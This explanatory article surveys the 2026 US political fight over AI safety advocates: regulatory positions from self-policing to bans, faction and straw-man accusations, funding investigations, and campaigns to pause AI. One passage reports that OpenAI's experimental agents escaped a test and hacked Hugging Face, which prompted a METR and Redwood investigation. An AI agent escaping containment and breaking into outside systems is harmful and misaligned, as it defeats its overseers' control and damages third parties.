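# Who calls for halting or strictly regulating AI, and whether AI safety advocates are a political faction

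## What are AI safety advocates accused of?

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In political debate, the phrase usually means keeping very capable systems from escaping human control, and AI safety advocates press companies and governments to guard against that loss of control. People describe these advocates in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Some call them an organised faction with a political aim they don't admit. Others say the advocate who wants to stop AI is a straw man, meaning that critics attack a weaker or more extreme position than the one their opponents hold.

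The dispute is years old, but it reached the White House in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow down. Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should slow, while other technology leaders quickly questioned Amodei's motives. President Trump called the danger a hoax and the efforts to limit AI a conspiracy, in posts that appear in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's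 new AI bogeyman*.

The advocates mostly fear existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. They usually attribute this risk to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental work. They worry that superintelligence could arrive quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a more capable one. Amodei thinks early signs of this process are already visible, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Most of the proposals in the dispute concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which are usually also among the most expensive to train.

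"Doomer" is a mostly hostile word for someone who thinks advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity. According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, most of these people originally called themselves AI safety advocates, until others with smaller worries adopted the name. An accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible with few legal limits, and some accelerationists use the name "e/acc". Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. It has funded much AI safety work, but also malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, so "effective altruist" and "doomer" are not synonyms, though the Pentagon's slogan equates them. Not everyone who wants strict rules fears extinction. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes a separate AI ethics camp, in which the computer scientist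 Timnit Gebru is a notable voice. Some members of this camp regard talk of superintelligence as a distraction from biased systems and mass surveillance.

### A scale of positions

Much of the confusion comes from treating "for regulation" as a single position. People hold at least six positions on regulation, from leaving AI companies alone to banning some of what they hope to build.

1. No new rules. Companies police themselves. In its strongest form this position adds preemption, a federal law's overriding of state laws on the same matter, with little put in the place of what it removes. Texas Public Radio counts David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, among those who want AI research and deployment free of regulation.
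2. Transparency and incident reporting. Companies disclose their safety practices and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed a law of this kind in September 2025. It gives firms 15 days to report a safety incident, with penalties of up to $1m, according to the Hindustan Times.
3. Compulsory testing, audits or licences. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would force developers to submit models to the government for testing.
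4. Pacing, the coordinated slowing of frontier development without stopping it. This is Amodei's position. He wants capabilities to advance slowly enough "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", a phrase that Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* takes from him.
5. A pause, which halts some AI development for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that he wants an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development".
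6. A ban, a legal prohibition on building a class of AI systems, with no end date or with one that depends on proof of safety. Senator Bernie Sanders, together with Representative Greg Casar, wants one for superintelligence.

The numbered steps overlap, and people move between them. Krueger's word "indefinite" puts him close to a ban. Sanders wants both a pause and a ban, and the pause would have an effect sooner, since a ban on superintelligence alone could leave today's models on sale. In January 2026 Amodei was still describing transparency legislation as the right place to start (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but by September he was asking for pacing. One House bill would let the Commerce Department suspend models that pose an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or at least $1bn in damage. That power belongs with compulsory testing rather than with a pause, because work on all other models could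 continue.

It also matters whether a slowdown is voluntary or required. Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" if their unreleased models scared them, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), but he objected to the idea that they needed anyone's permission. Vice-President J.D. Vance likewise said that firms "building Frankenstein" should stop voluntarily. Someone on the first step of the scale can therefore accept a slowdown as long as no law requires it, so the scale makes most sense as a measure of what people want to make legally binding.

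Amodei's call for pacing is hard to classify because he asks for both some slowing and some oversight. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, describes a plan that starts with outside evaluators who have offices and badges inside the labs, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised without waiting for a law. Next would come coordination among companies with government help, and then agreements that include authoritarian states. The plan sets no dates. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* fairly criticizes the companies backing the plan because none has named a forthcoming model that it will delay. Until one does, outsiders will struggle to distinguish pacing from a thorough audit.

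### Faction and straw man

Critics accuse AI safety advocates of being a faction that shares an organisation, money and a political aim. Sacks calls them the "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested in September that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season, according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). In a post that Mother Jones reproduces in *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), Trump promised that the people behind the warnings would turn out to be working for others who do not have America's interests at heart.

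The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* is the fullest attempt at proof. It begins in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. A week after the disclosure, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and the Review traces both to effective altruism. Two of Encode's funders have ties to Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and a prominent donor to the movement. Other links are weaker. Part of the case against Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, is that he has had an account on the movement's web forum since 2015 and spoke at its conference in 2016.

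Critics who accuse AI safety advocates of being a political faction disagree about whose faction it is. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, accuses them of being ideologues who are trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. From the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* also describes a coalition with money, media and lobbyists, but objects that the movement gives the very rich a moral excuse for amassing power.

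The straw-man charge applies mostly to the critics of AI safety advocates. The charge is that hardly anyone wants AI stopped, or that critics treat a moderate as if he did. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that there should be no moratorium on the technology. Amodei hadn't asked for one, but other people had, going back at least to a 2023 open letter that Musk signed, so Johnson was rejecting a real proposal. The White House's treatment of Amodei is a clearer example. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the president's allies have made him the face of "doomerism", though he runs one of the leading AI companies and says he wants to keep developing the technology.

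One AI sceptic attacked online may even have been invented as an easy target. Lorenz and Johnston report in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* that in October an X account named "Doomers are dumb" began sparring with "Jonathan Doomer", a self-proclaimed AI sceptic who had started posting about AI that same day. They link such accounts to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). The shared date is suggestive but does not show who ran the accounts.

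The straw-man charge, that nobody makes a given demand, and the faction charge, that a powerful faction is behind it, can't both be true of the same position. Yet the same critics can come close to making both. A memo that circulated in the White House in September, written by a Trump political adviser who works outside it, describes effective altruism as a fringe but also credits it with having "built the AI-doom pipeline". A small group can be rich and well placed, as many successful lobbies are, so the memo doesn't quite contradict itself. But it shows why critics need to specify which step on the scale each charge refers to. There could be a strong faction for pacing and almost nobody for a ban, in which case the faction charge would be right about the organisation and the straw-man charge would be right about the demand for a ban.

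A critic can also claim that advocates who ask for pacing secretly want a ban. The problem is that every moderate statement then counts as further evidence of concealment. But the claim has some basis. *Lying is cowardice not strategy*, a 2023 post on the web forum LessWrong, criticizes people in AI safety who privately think a saner world would stop the race to human-level AI but keep quiet about it to protect their influence. The criticism came from someone who wanted a halt and was angry that others kept quiet.

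### How to test the charges

The first test of whether a view is a straw man is whether any named person has stated it in their own words. Krueger and Sanders have, so the claim that nobody wants AI development halted is false. How many people agree with them is much harder to establish, and popular polls are a poor guide. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured "slowing or stopping" AI development, but that wording covers pacing, a pause and a ban. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but people who share that worry can want very different laws.

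Critics may also attribute the view to the wrong people. Readers can check this by comparing what a critic says about a named person with what that person has publicly asked for. Because people can hide their beliefs, the public demand should be taken as sincere unless there is direct evidence of a different private one, such as a leaked message or an admission.

The faction charge needs more evidence, because it makes more claims.

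- Common funding. Do a few donors pay for most of the advocacy, and do they conceal it? Shared money alone proves little. Two venture capitalists, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founded Leading the Future with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to support pro-AI candidates, and that is common funding too.
- Common demands. Do the members stand on the same step? Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, spoke at the same Washington conference on 15 September. Sanders wanted a treaty with China, and Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI.
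- Common party. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of effective altruists leaned left. That describes one movement's members, and Hawley and Bannon are on the right.
- A motive other than the one stated. The main candidate is regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by the firms they govern, to those firms' advantage. Sacks also suspects that the labs fear product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack.

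Trump raised a good objection to that last suspicion, probably without meaning to, by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. If the rules would ruin the companies, self-interest is a strange explanation for wanting them. Self-interest could still explain it if the rules would hurt small rivals more than large firms, but anyone who argues this has to show it from what the rules contain.

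Passing one of these tests isn't enough to make a group a faction. A group whose members share donors but make incompatible demands looks more like an ordinary philanthropic field, and effective altruists describe themselves in much the same way. According to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the movement has no leader or spokesperson, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, headed by Zachary Robinson, supports it without directing it. This is only a partial answer, because a movement can coordinate without a leader.

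### Motive and truth

Even if the tests showed that a single donor had paid for all of the advocates' work, their warning could still be true. It is a claim about what certain machines will do, which doesn't depend on who funded the advocates.

Motive matters when people can't check a claim and have to judge the person making it, and a financial interest is a reason for caution. Outsiders can't check many of the claims in this dispute, because the labs see their unreleased models before anyone else does. Sacks conceded this when he told Altman and Amodei "I don't see what you see in the lab". The remedy is evidence that outsiders can inspect. In August two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page investigation of the Hugging Face hack. The Stanford Review treats the investigation as groundwork for the slowdown campaign and turns to the background of METR's founder.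 Her background might be a reason to want a second investigator, but it has no bearing on whether the agents broke in.

The same caution applies to people who call the risks overblown. Jensen Huang, one of the industry's leading opponents of a slowdown, runs Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. His commercial interest is at least as plain as Amodei's, and it doesn't prove him wrong either.

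Some accusers keep these questions separate. The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I’m an AI Zealot* alleges that effective altruists in San Francisco secretly built Humans First, a group that protests against data centres, and used conservatives as its public representatives. It also grants that plenty of conservative scepticism about AI is genuine.

thezvi argues that if AI companies were using fear as marketing, they would hardly discourage their own staff from talking about extinction, and worried employees wouldn't keep having to resign to speak. This is decent evidence that the employees mean what they say, and somewhat weaker evidence that their chief executives do. But sincerity doesn't show that the advocates are right, since people have given up good jobs over dangers that never arrived.

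## Who makes the accusations, and how have they changed since 2023?

Marc Andreessen made two of the main accusations in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the fear of an AI catastrophe a "cult", and he divided the people who want AI restricted into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the churchgoers who supported Prohibition in the United States and the smugglers who profited from it. In his account, Baptists sincerely believe that new rules will prevent a disaster, while Bootleggers expect to profit from the rules. The Bootleggers include AI executives who want the government to shield them from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He suspected some overlap between the groups, because some apparent Baptists receive salaries or grants for raising the alarm.

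Andreessen had an obvious stake. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies, and he later helped found Leading the Future. But he was more careful than most later accusers, because he usually attributed cult-like belief and the profit motive to different people. Profiteers need others to believe the prophecy but, unlike cult members, don't have to believe it themselves, so anyone who accuses the same person of both should explain how the two fit together.

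### From a cult to a coalition

In January 2025 the magazine Palladium described AI safety advocates as a coalition rather than a cult. It named six organisations that lobby or campaign for AI safety, including the Center for AI Safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Pause AI, and claimed that members of the coalition were taking key jobs in the American and British governments.

Palladium, though, mostly criticized the coalition's competence, calling its political strategy "hopelessly confused". It said advocates hope a slowdown will make AI development more careful, but almost none of them can explain why it would. It also argued that a government persuaded that AI will decide humanity's future will want the technology for its military, so it won't regulate the research to a halt. Palladium thought the advocates had already made this mistake once, when their warnings about superintelligence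 inspired the entrepreneurs who founded OpenAI and other leading labs.

This accusation can be checked against events, unlike a charge of hidden motives, and it has held up fairly well. In September 2026 the Pentagon responded to calls for a slowdown by promising that the United States would "continue to be AI DOMINANT". This doesn't exactly match what Palladium predicted, because it expected the government to believe the advocates' warnings, and the officials behind that promise were dismissing them.

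Palladium also claimed that most of the coalition sees a complete halt as desirable but impractical. People in politics often ask for less than they want, which is deceptive only if they deny wanting more.

### Who pays for the warnings?

Later in 2025, the accusations shifted to funding. OpenAI sent subpoenas to AI safety non-profits, including Encode, which had criticised the company's restructuring and supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. According to AllMind, a site that summarises AI news, OpenAI cited "transparency questions" about how these groups were funded and whether they were coordinating. Because Musk runs a competing AI company, OpenAI was in effect asking whether a rival was paying for the criticism.

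*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and Trump's adviser David Sacks separately alleged that some AI safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Sacks mainly targeted Anthropic, which he accused of regulatory capture for supporting California's safety-reporting law. The safety groups replied that Silicon Valley was trying to intimidate its critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected to the company's subpoenas.

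OpenAI had more at stake than most accusers, since the non-profits were opposing a change to its corporate structure. It also had more power than an essayist, because a subpoena can force a small charity to hire lawyers and hand over its correspondence. The question about funding was legitimate, but the fact that OpenAI asked it isn't evidence for any particular answer.

Within a year, the Stanford Review had traced Encode to effective altruism instead of Musk. Both accounts could be true, since Encode could have several kinds of donors, but it has now been suspected of being a front for two quite different patrons. By September 2026, OpenAI's position had also changed. Altman had endorsed pacing, and critics were accusing his company of belonging to the conspiracy.

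Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the AI education company DeepLearning.AI and runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) that an "anti-AI coalition" looks for whatever message will turn the public against AI. As evidence, he cited a large study in which a British group tested alarming messages. Warnings about human extinction largely failed, warnings about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage worked better, and warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng expected many more messages on the themes that worked. He drew a comparison with nuclear power, where he blames oil companies for spreading fears that held back a cleaner source of energy.

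Ng was fairer to his opponents than most other accusers. He said he respects people who sincerely worry about extinction, even though he deeply disagrees with them, and that warfare, jobs and children's welfare deserve serious attention. He also said he favored the White House's proposal for federal law to override state laws limiting AI development.

Message testing proves little by itself, since campaigns for almost any cause do it. Ng's better suggestion is to ask whether an advocate's position stays consistent or changes with what persuades the public. The people who kept warning about extinction while that message was failing do fairly well by this standard. Ng wrote that "our community beat it back", but the message didn't fail for long. In September, the pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, according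 to figures that thezvi quotes.

### Trump's hoax

On 14 September 2026, President Trump made the accusation himself. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, grouped it with the Russia investigation, his two impeachments and climate change, and called himself the "Hoax Buster". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In a post that the Hindustan Times quotes, he called people who wanted a slowdown "treasonists".

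Trump predicted that AI won't take over the world and accused people of spreading that fear on purpose, but he was vague about who they were. Basu reports that he blamed Democrats for stoking the panic. Elsewhere, he blamed "brilliantly run Destructive Forces". In the post about a "SICK conspiracy", he said only that China was happy about it.

Some details in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) are hard to reconcile with the conspiracy Trump alleges. According to an anonymous source, Trump had met Altman only the week before, on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention in Dallas. Trump boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. If a president has to stop an AI company from doing bad things, then some of the danger is real, and the disagreement is over who should prevent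 it.

Trump's stake is both political and financial. Basu argues that he has come to see the AI boom as his own achievement and the safety warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. The New Republic leans left, but its article *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* cites his public 2026 disclosures, which list millions of dollars of share purchases in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies pursuing AI projects.

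On the same Monday, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during Huang's live interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience, and the two men agreed that there was too much alarm about AI. The Dossier, a newsletter that sides with the accusers, quotes Huang at the summit calling the doom campaign "made up".

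Besides his commercial interest, Huang has close ties to the president, so the two are hardly independent sources. Those ties became plainer on 23 November, when Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive. Days earlier, it had rejected his offer to return after a scandal over an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. According to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Trump took credit for the reversal, saying "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do".

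### Americanism against effective altruism

In the same week as Trump's post, the Pentagon linked the supposed conspiracy to effective altruism in a post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", which the White House reposted. Scribner reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

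Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had used the label earlier in 2026, when the Pentagon was angry with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over the limits the company set on military use of its models. He complained that effective altruists used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission", a remark that Forlini quotes alongside the September statements. That dispute had little to do with human extinction, but by September officials were using the same label for anyone who wanted AI to slow down.

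Vice-President Vance made a different accusation. He asked why the largest AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and suggested, in The Dossier's account, that the campaign might be a "Trojan horse" to protect those companies from competitors. This is Andreessen's Bootlegger accusation again. It is hard to reconcile with President Trump's, because Vance was suggesting that regulation might help the companies asking for it, while Trump had just said it would bankrupt them.

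The memo that began circulating in the White House the following week made the ideological charge most fully. Its author wrote that effective altruism puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". He named Dario Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", he listed Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and her husband, who once led a philanthropy that works on AI safety.

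The family ties are real, but the memo also covers abortion, veganism and legal rights for "digital minds", and Curi and Caputo note that it doesn't directly connect any of these with Amodei. He says he isn't a member of the movement, and his sister told *Wired* in 2025 that she doesn't "identify with that terminology". Curi and Caputo's sources suggest that some of the hostility was cultural and predated the debate over pacing. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with the president, White House officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump.

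According to Forlini, the administration had its own reasons for wanting a villain. It feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI shares had pushed up. She describes the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it turns into law. Some people outside Trump's base dislike the movement too. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

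### How partisan writers use the charge

Partisan outlets took these accusations further. The Dossier claims that AI "doomers" want to build a cartel and "a U.N. for AI", and to negotiate a deal with China like the Paris climate agreement. It accuses Amodei of wanting to gain power for his "ideological bubble" and shut out smaller competitors, which would make him both Baptist and Bootlegger. Some of this exaggerates what Amodei asked for. His plan does end in agreements that include China, so it is not the "unilateral disarmament" that The Dossier calls it.

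Jordan Schachtel, who writes the newsletter The Dossier, is also senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a political group with ties to Sacks that doesn't disclose its donors.

A second line of attack concerned Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) repeats a claim by the outlet Pirate Wires that the communications firm DEY. was working with him. The claim rests on a 9 September email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview, and on two unnamed people. DEY. also represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of stopping superintelligence. When Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on the whistleblowing and "coming out", he replied "Not at all". He told the *Washington Post* that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote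 the announcement before he posted it, though about ten people in a group chat helped spread it afterwards.

An email from the day after the post fits what Coxon told the *Post* better than what he told Fox. Even if Pirate Wires is right, it has shown only that he got help with interviews after his post went viral. A publicist's involvement wouldn't reveal who wrote the warning or whether Coxon believed it, although RedState's headline treats it as exposing the whistleblower. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving before they vested, but he still owns some OpenAI shares.

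### October to December 2026

In September, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm about AI was linked to the growing threat that open-source models pose to the big labs. The accusation about competition grew more specific in October, when *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reported critics' warning that the safety campaign aims to sideline American companies that favour such models.

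Andreessen's word "cult" also came back. AFP reports that by 9 November the *New York Post* had called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the *Daily Caller* had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". AFP attributes the line about shrimp to "a White House memo", which overstates the line's authority, since its author didn't work there. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism replied mildly that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the movement could explain them better.

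RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Sparks Backlash from Critics* (2026) reproduces a 27 October post in which Trump announced that the government would soon ban the term "artificial intelligence" from official documents and use "Super Intelligence" instead. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, he said on 28 November that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would make the new term mandatory, but he didn't explain for whom. Some of the sharpest objections came from the right, including from Brit Hume of Fox News, who replied that no government agency could make any name for the technology compulsory.

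The name is a strange choice for someone who calls the dangers a hoax, because advocates use "superintelligence" for the thing they fear. It could also confuse the debate over what advocates want. A bill to ban superintelligence targets a system that nobody has shown to exist, but if "Super Intelligence" becomes the official name for AI in general, the same bill will sound like a ban on existing AI, including chatbots.

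In the three months to late November, critics accused Anthropic both of trying to hold AI back and of planning to build very powerful AI systems and then hand power over to them. In *AI #196*, thezvi describes the debate about the second charge, called "Handoverism". Amodei replied to it at length. thezvi, who wants AI development to slow down, doubts that Anthropic has a plan at all. The people making the second charge share many of the safety advocates' fears, and they object that Anthropic keeps building the technology.

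### Who is behind the backlash?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) investigated the accusers themselves, starting with the many hostile posts on X after Coxon's resignation. He used keyword searches, with help from AI tools, to collect over 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that were promoting the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the research organisation METR and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

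Versions of these arguments had long existed, but Johnston found that each one spiked immediately after 8 September. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House or the AI industry, including Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House itself and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Johnston concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He conceded that many well-funded groups are also trying to publicise warnings about AI, and that they deserve scepticism too.

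Johnston's evidence supports part of this. It shows that people with a stake in AI, or in the administration's policy, were prominent among the loudest critics. It can't show what share of all criticism came from them, because he searched for accounts that were pushing these arguments, and different keywords or accounts might have turned up different critics. AI-assisted sorting can also misclassify posts, especially sarcastic ones.

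The spike is weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's thread had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote, and Amodei's essay followed four days later, so thousands of strangers had a reason to argue about AI safety in the same week. Ties between accounts don't prove that anyone gave instructions either. The Stanford Review's case against the advocates has the same weakness, since it also relies on shared connections and suggestive timing.

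Some of the loudest critics had no industry connection that Johnston knew of. He names the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and on the left Jim Stewartson, who dismisses safety fears as hype that benefits the industry. These critics make it harder to explain the whole backlash by money. Stewartson's view is also incompatible with the White House's, because he thinks the companies talk about doom to make their products look powerful, while Trump thinks the talk will ruin the companies.

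Johnston both investigates this dispute and takes part in it. He runs The Midas Project, a watchdog group that has campaigned against OpenAI and that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. Model Republic, which published the study, is connected to the group. He also worked with Taylor Lorenz on the investigation that linked anti-"doomer" meme accounts to Leading the Future. His interest deserves the same weight as Schachtel's, though his method at least lets others repeat the search.

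Other Model Republic articles investigate possible payments. One concerned Acutus, a news site that accused safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism" after an attack on Altman's home. According to PauseAI's summary, *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, more than a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy, and one of its journalists was fake. PauseAI campaigns for a pause and was one of the site's targets. It suggests a link between the site and OpenAI but does not establish one.

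The best evidence of organised promotion came on 16 November, when Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified over 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share largely pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Their shortened links all passed through the same tracking address, which the investigation connects to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks. The investigation counted at least two dozen campaigns about AI. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group tied to Leading the Future. Other campaigns promoted Schachtel's articles.

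A shared payment system is much stronger evidence of coordination than a shared opinion, but it doesn't show who paid. Most posts didn't mention a sponsor, and Urban Legend, which declined to comment, works for many clients whose aims sometimes conflict. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety line on AI, so someone who shares that view may have been paying influencers too.

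## Who calls for AI development to be halted or banned?

Public demands to stop some AI development go back at least to March 2023. The people who make them disagree about what should stop and for how long. Some asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, others want a halt that could last decades, and two members of Congress want to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

### The six-month letter

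The best-known call for a temporary halt is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technology. FLI called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the month the letter came out. FLI wanted the pause to start immediately, include every key developer and be open to outside verification. If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

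Only a few companies could train such models. Everyone else could continue their research, and current products would stay on sale, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023).

Under the letter's proposal, labs and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also listed longer-term reforms, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm. Within days, Future of Life Institute staff conceded that the reforms would take longer than six months.

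The letter doesn't say what should happen if the protocols aren't ready after six months. The words "at least" leave room for an extension, and the letter says developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive, which could take years. Critics can fairly say that the letter's reasoning supports an open-ended halt, even though it called for a short one.

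More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited scientists, advised FLI on the text and signed it, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter's page lists 31,810 signatures. Higher figures have circulated, but the lower count is safer because FLI admits that people maliciously added false names in the first days.

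None of the leading labs paused.

### What the signatories wanted

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the early signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in all. About one in four (37) responded. The students interviewed 21 of them, and the others answered written questions.

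Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. "More than a few" thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, disagreed with both the letter's request and its reasons. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

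Many of the interviewees wanted a pause. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, called stepping back "a particularly wise decision". James Koppel went much further than the letter. He thought that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build them.

Signatories who didn't expect a pause mostly hoped to alert regulators and the public, and some thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious without looking weak. Every respondent thought AI was developing too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the free market. But a large majority didn't share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter, and many worried more about misinformation, lost jobs or the concentration of power. Perilli said he didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. Benjamin Rosman,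 a computer scientist in South Africa, said, "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this."

The sample is small and self-selected, and the paper was coursework that wasn't peer reviewed. It covers early signatories, many of whom FLI had invited personally, so it can't show what share of all 31,810 signatories wanted a literal pause. It does show that signing the letter is poor evidence of wanting AI stopped. Campaigners and critics both tend to forget this, since a large number of supporters suits both their arguments.

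### Campaigns for an open-ended halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign the letter because he thought its demands were too weak. In a March 2023 article for *TIME*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted countries to shut down large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap as training methods improved.

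Yudkowsky's often-quoted remark about air strikes describes how governments should enforce an international agreement. If a country outside the agreement was building a computing cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. It is wrong to present this as a call for campaigners to attack data centres, but he did argue for risking war, and critics who find that extreme are responding to a position he took.

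Other groups also want an open-ended halt. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. It lobbies politicians and holds protests. Stop AI, based in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience. Police have arrested members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

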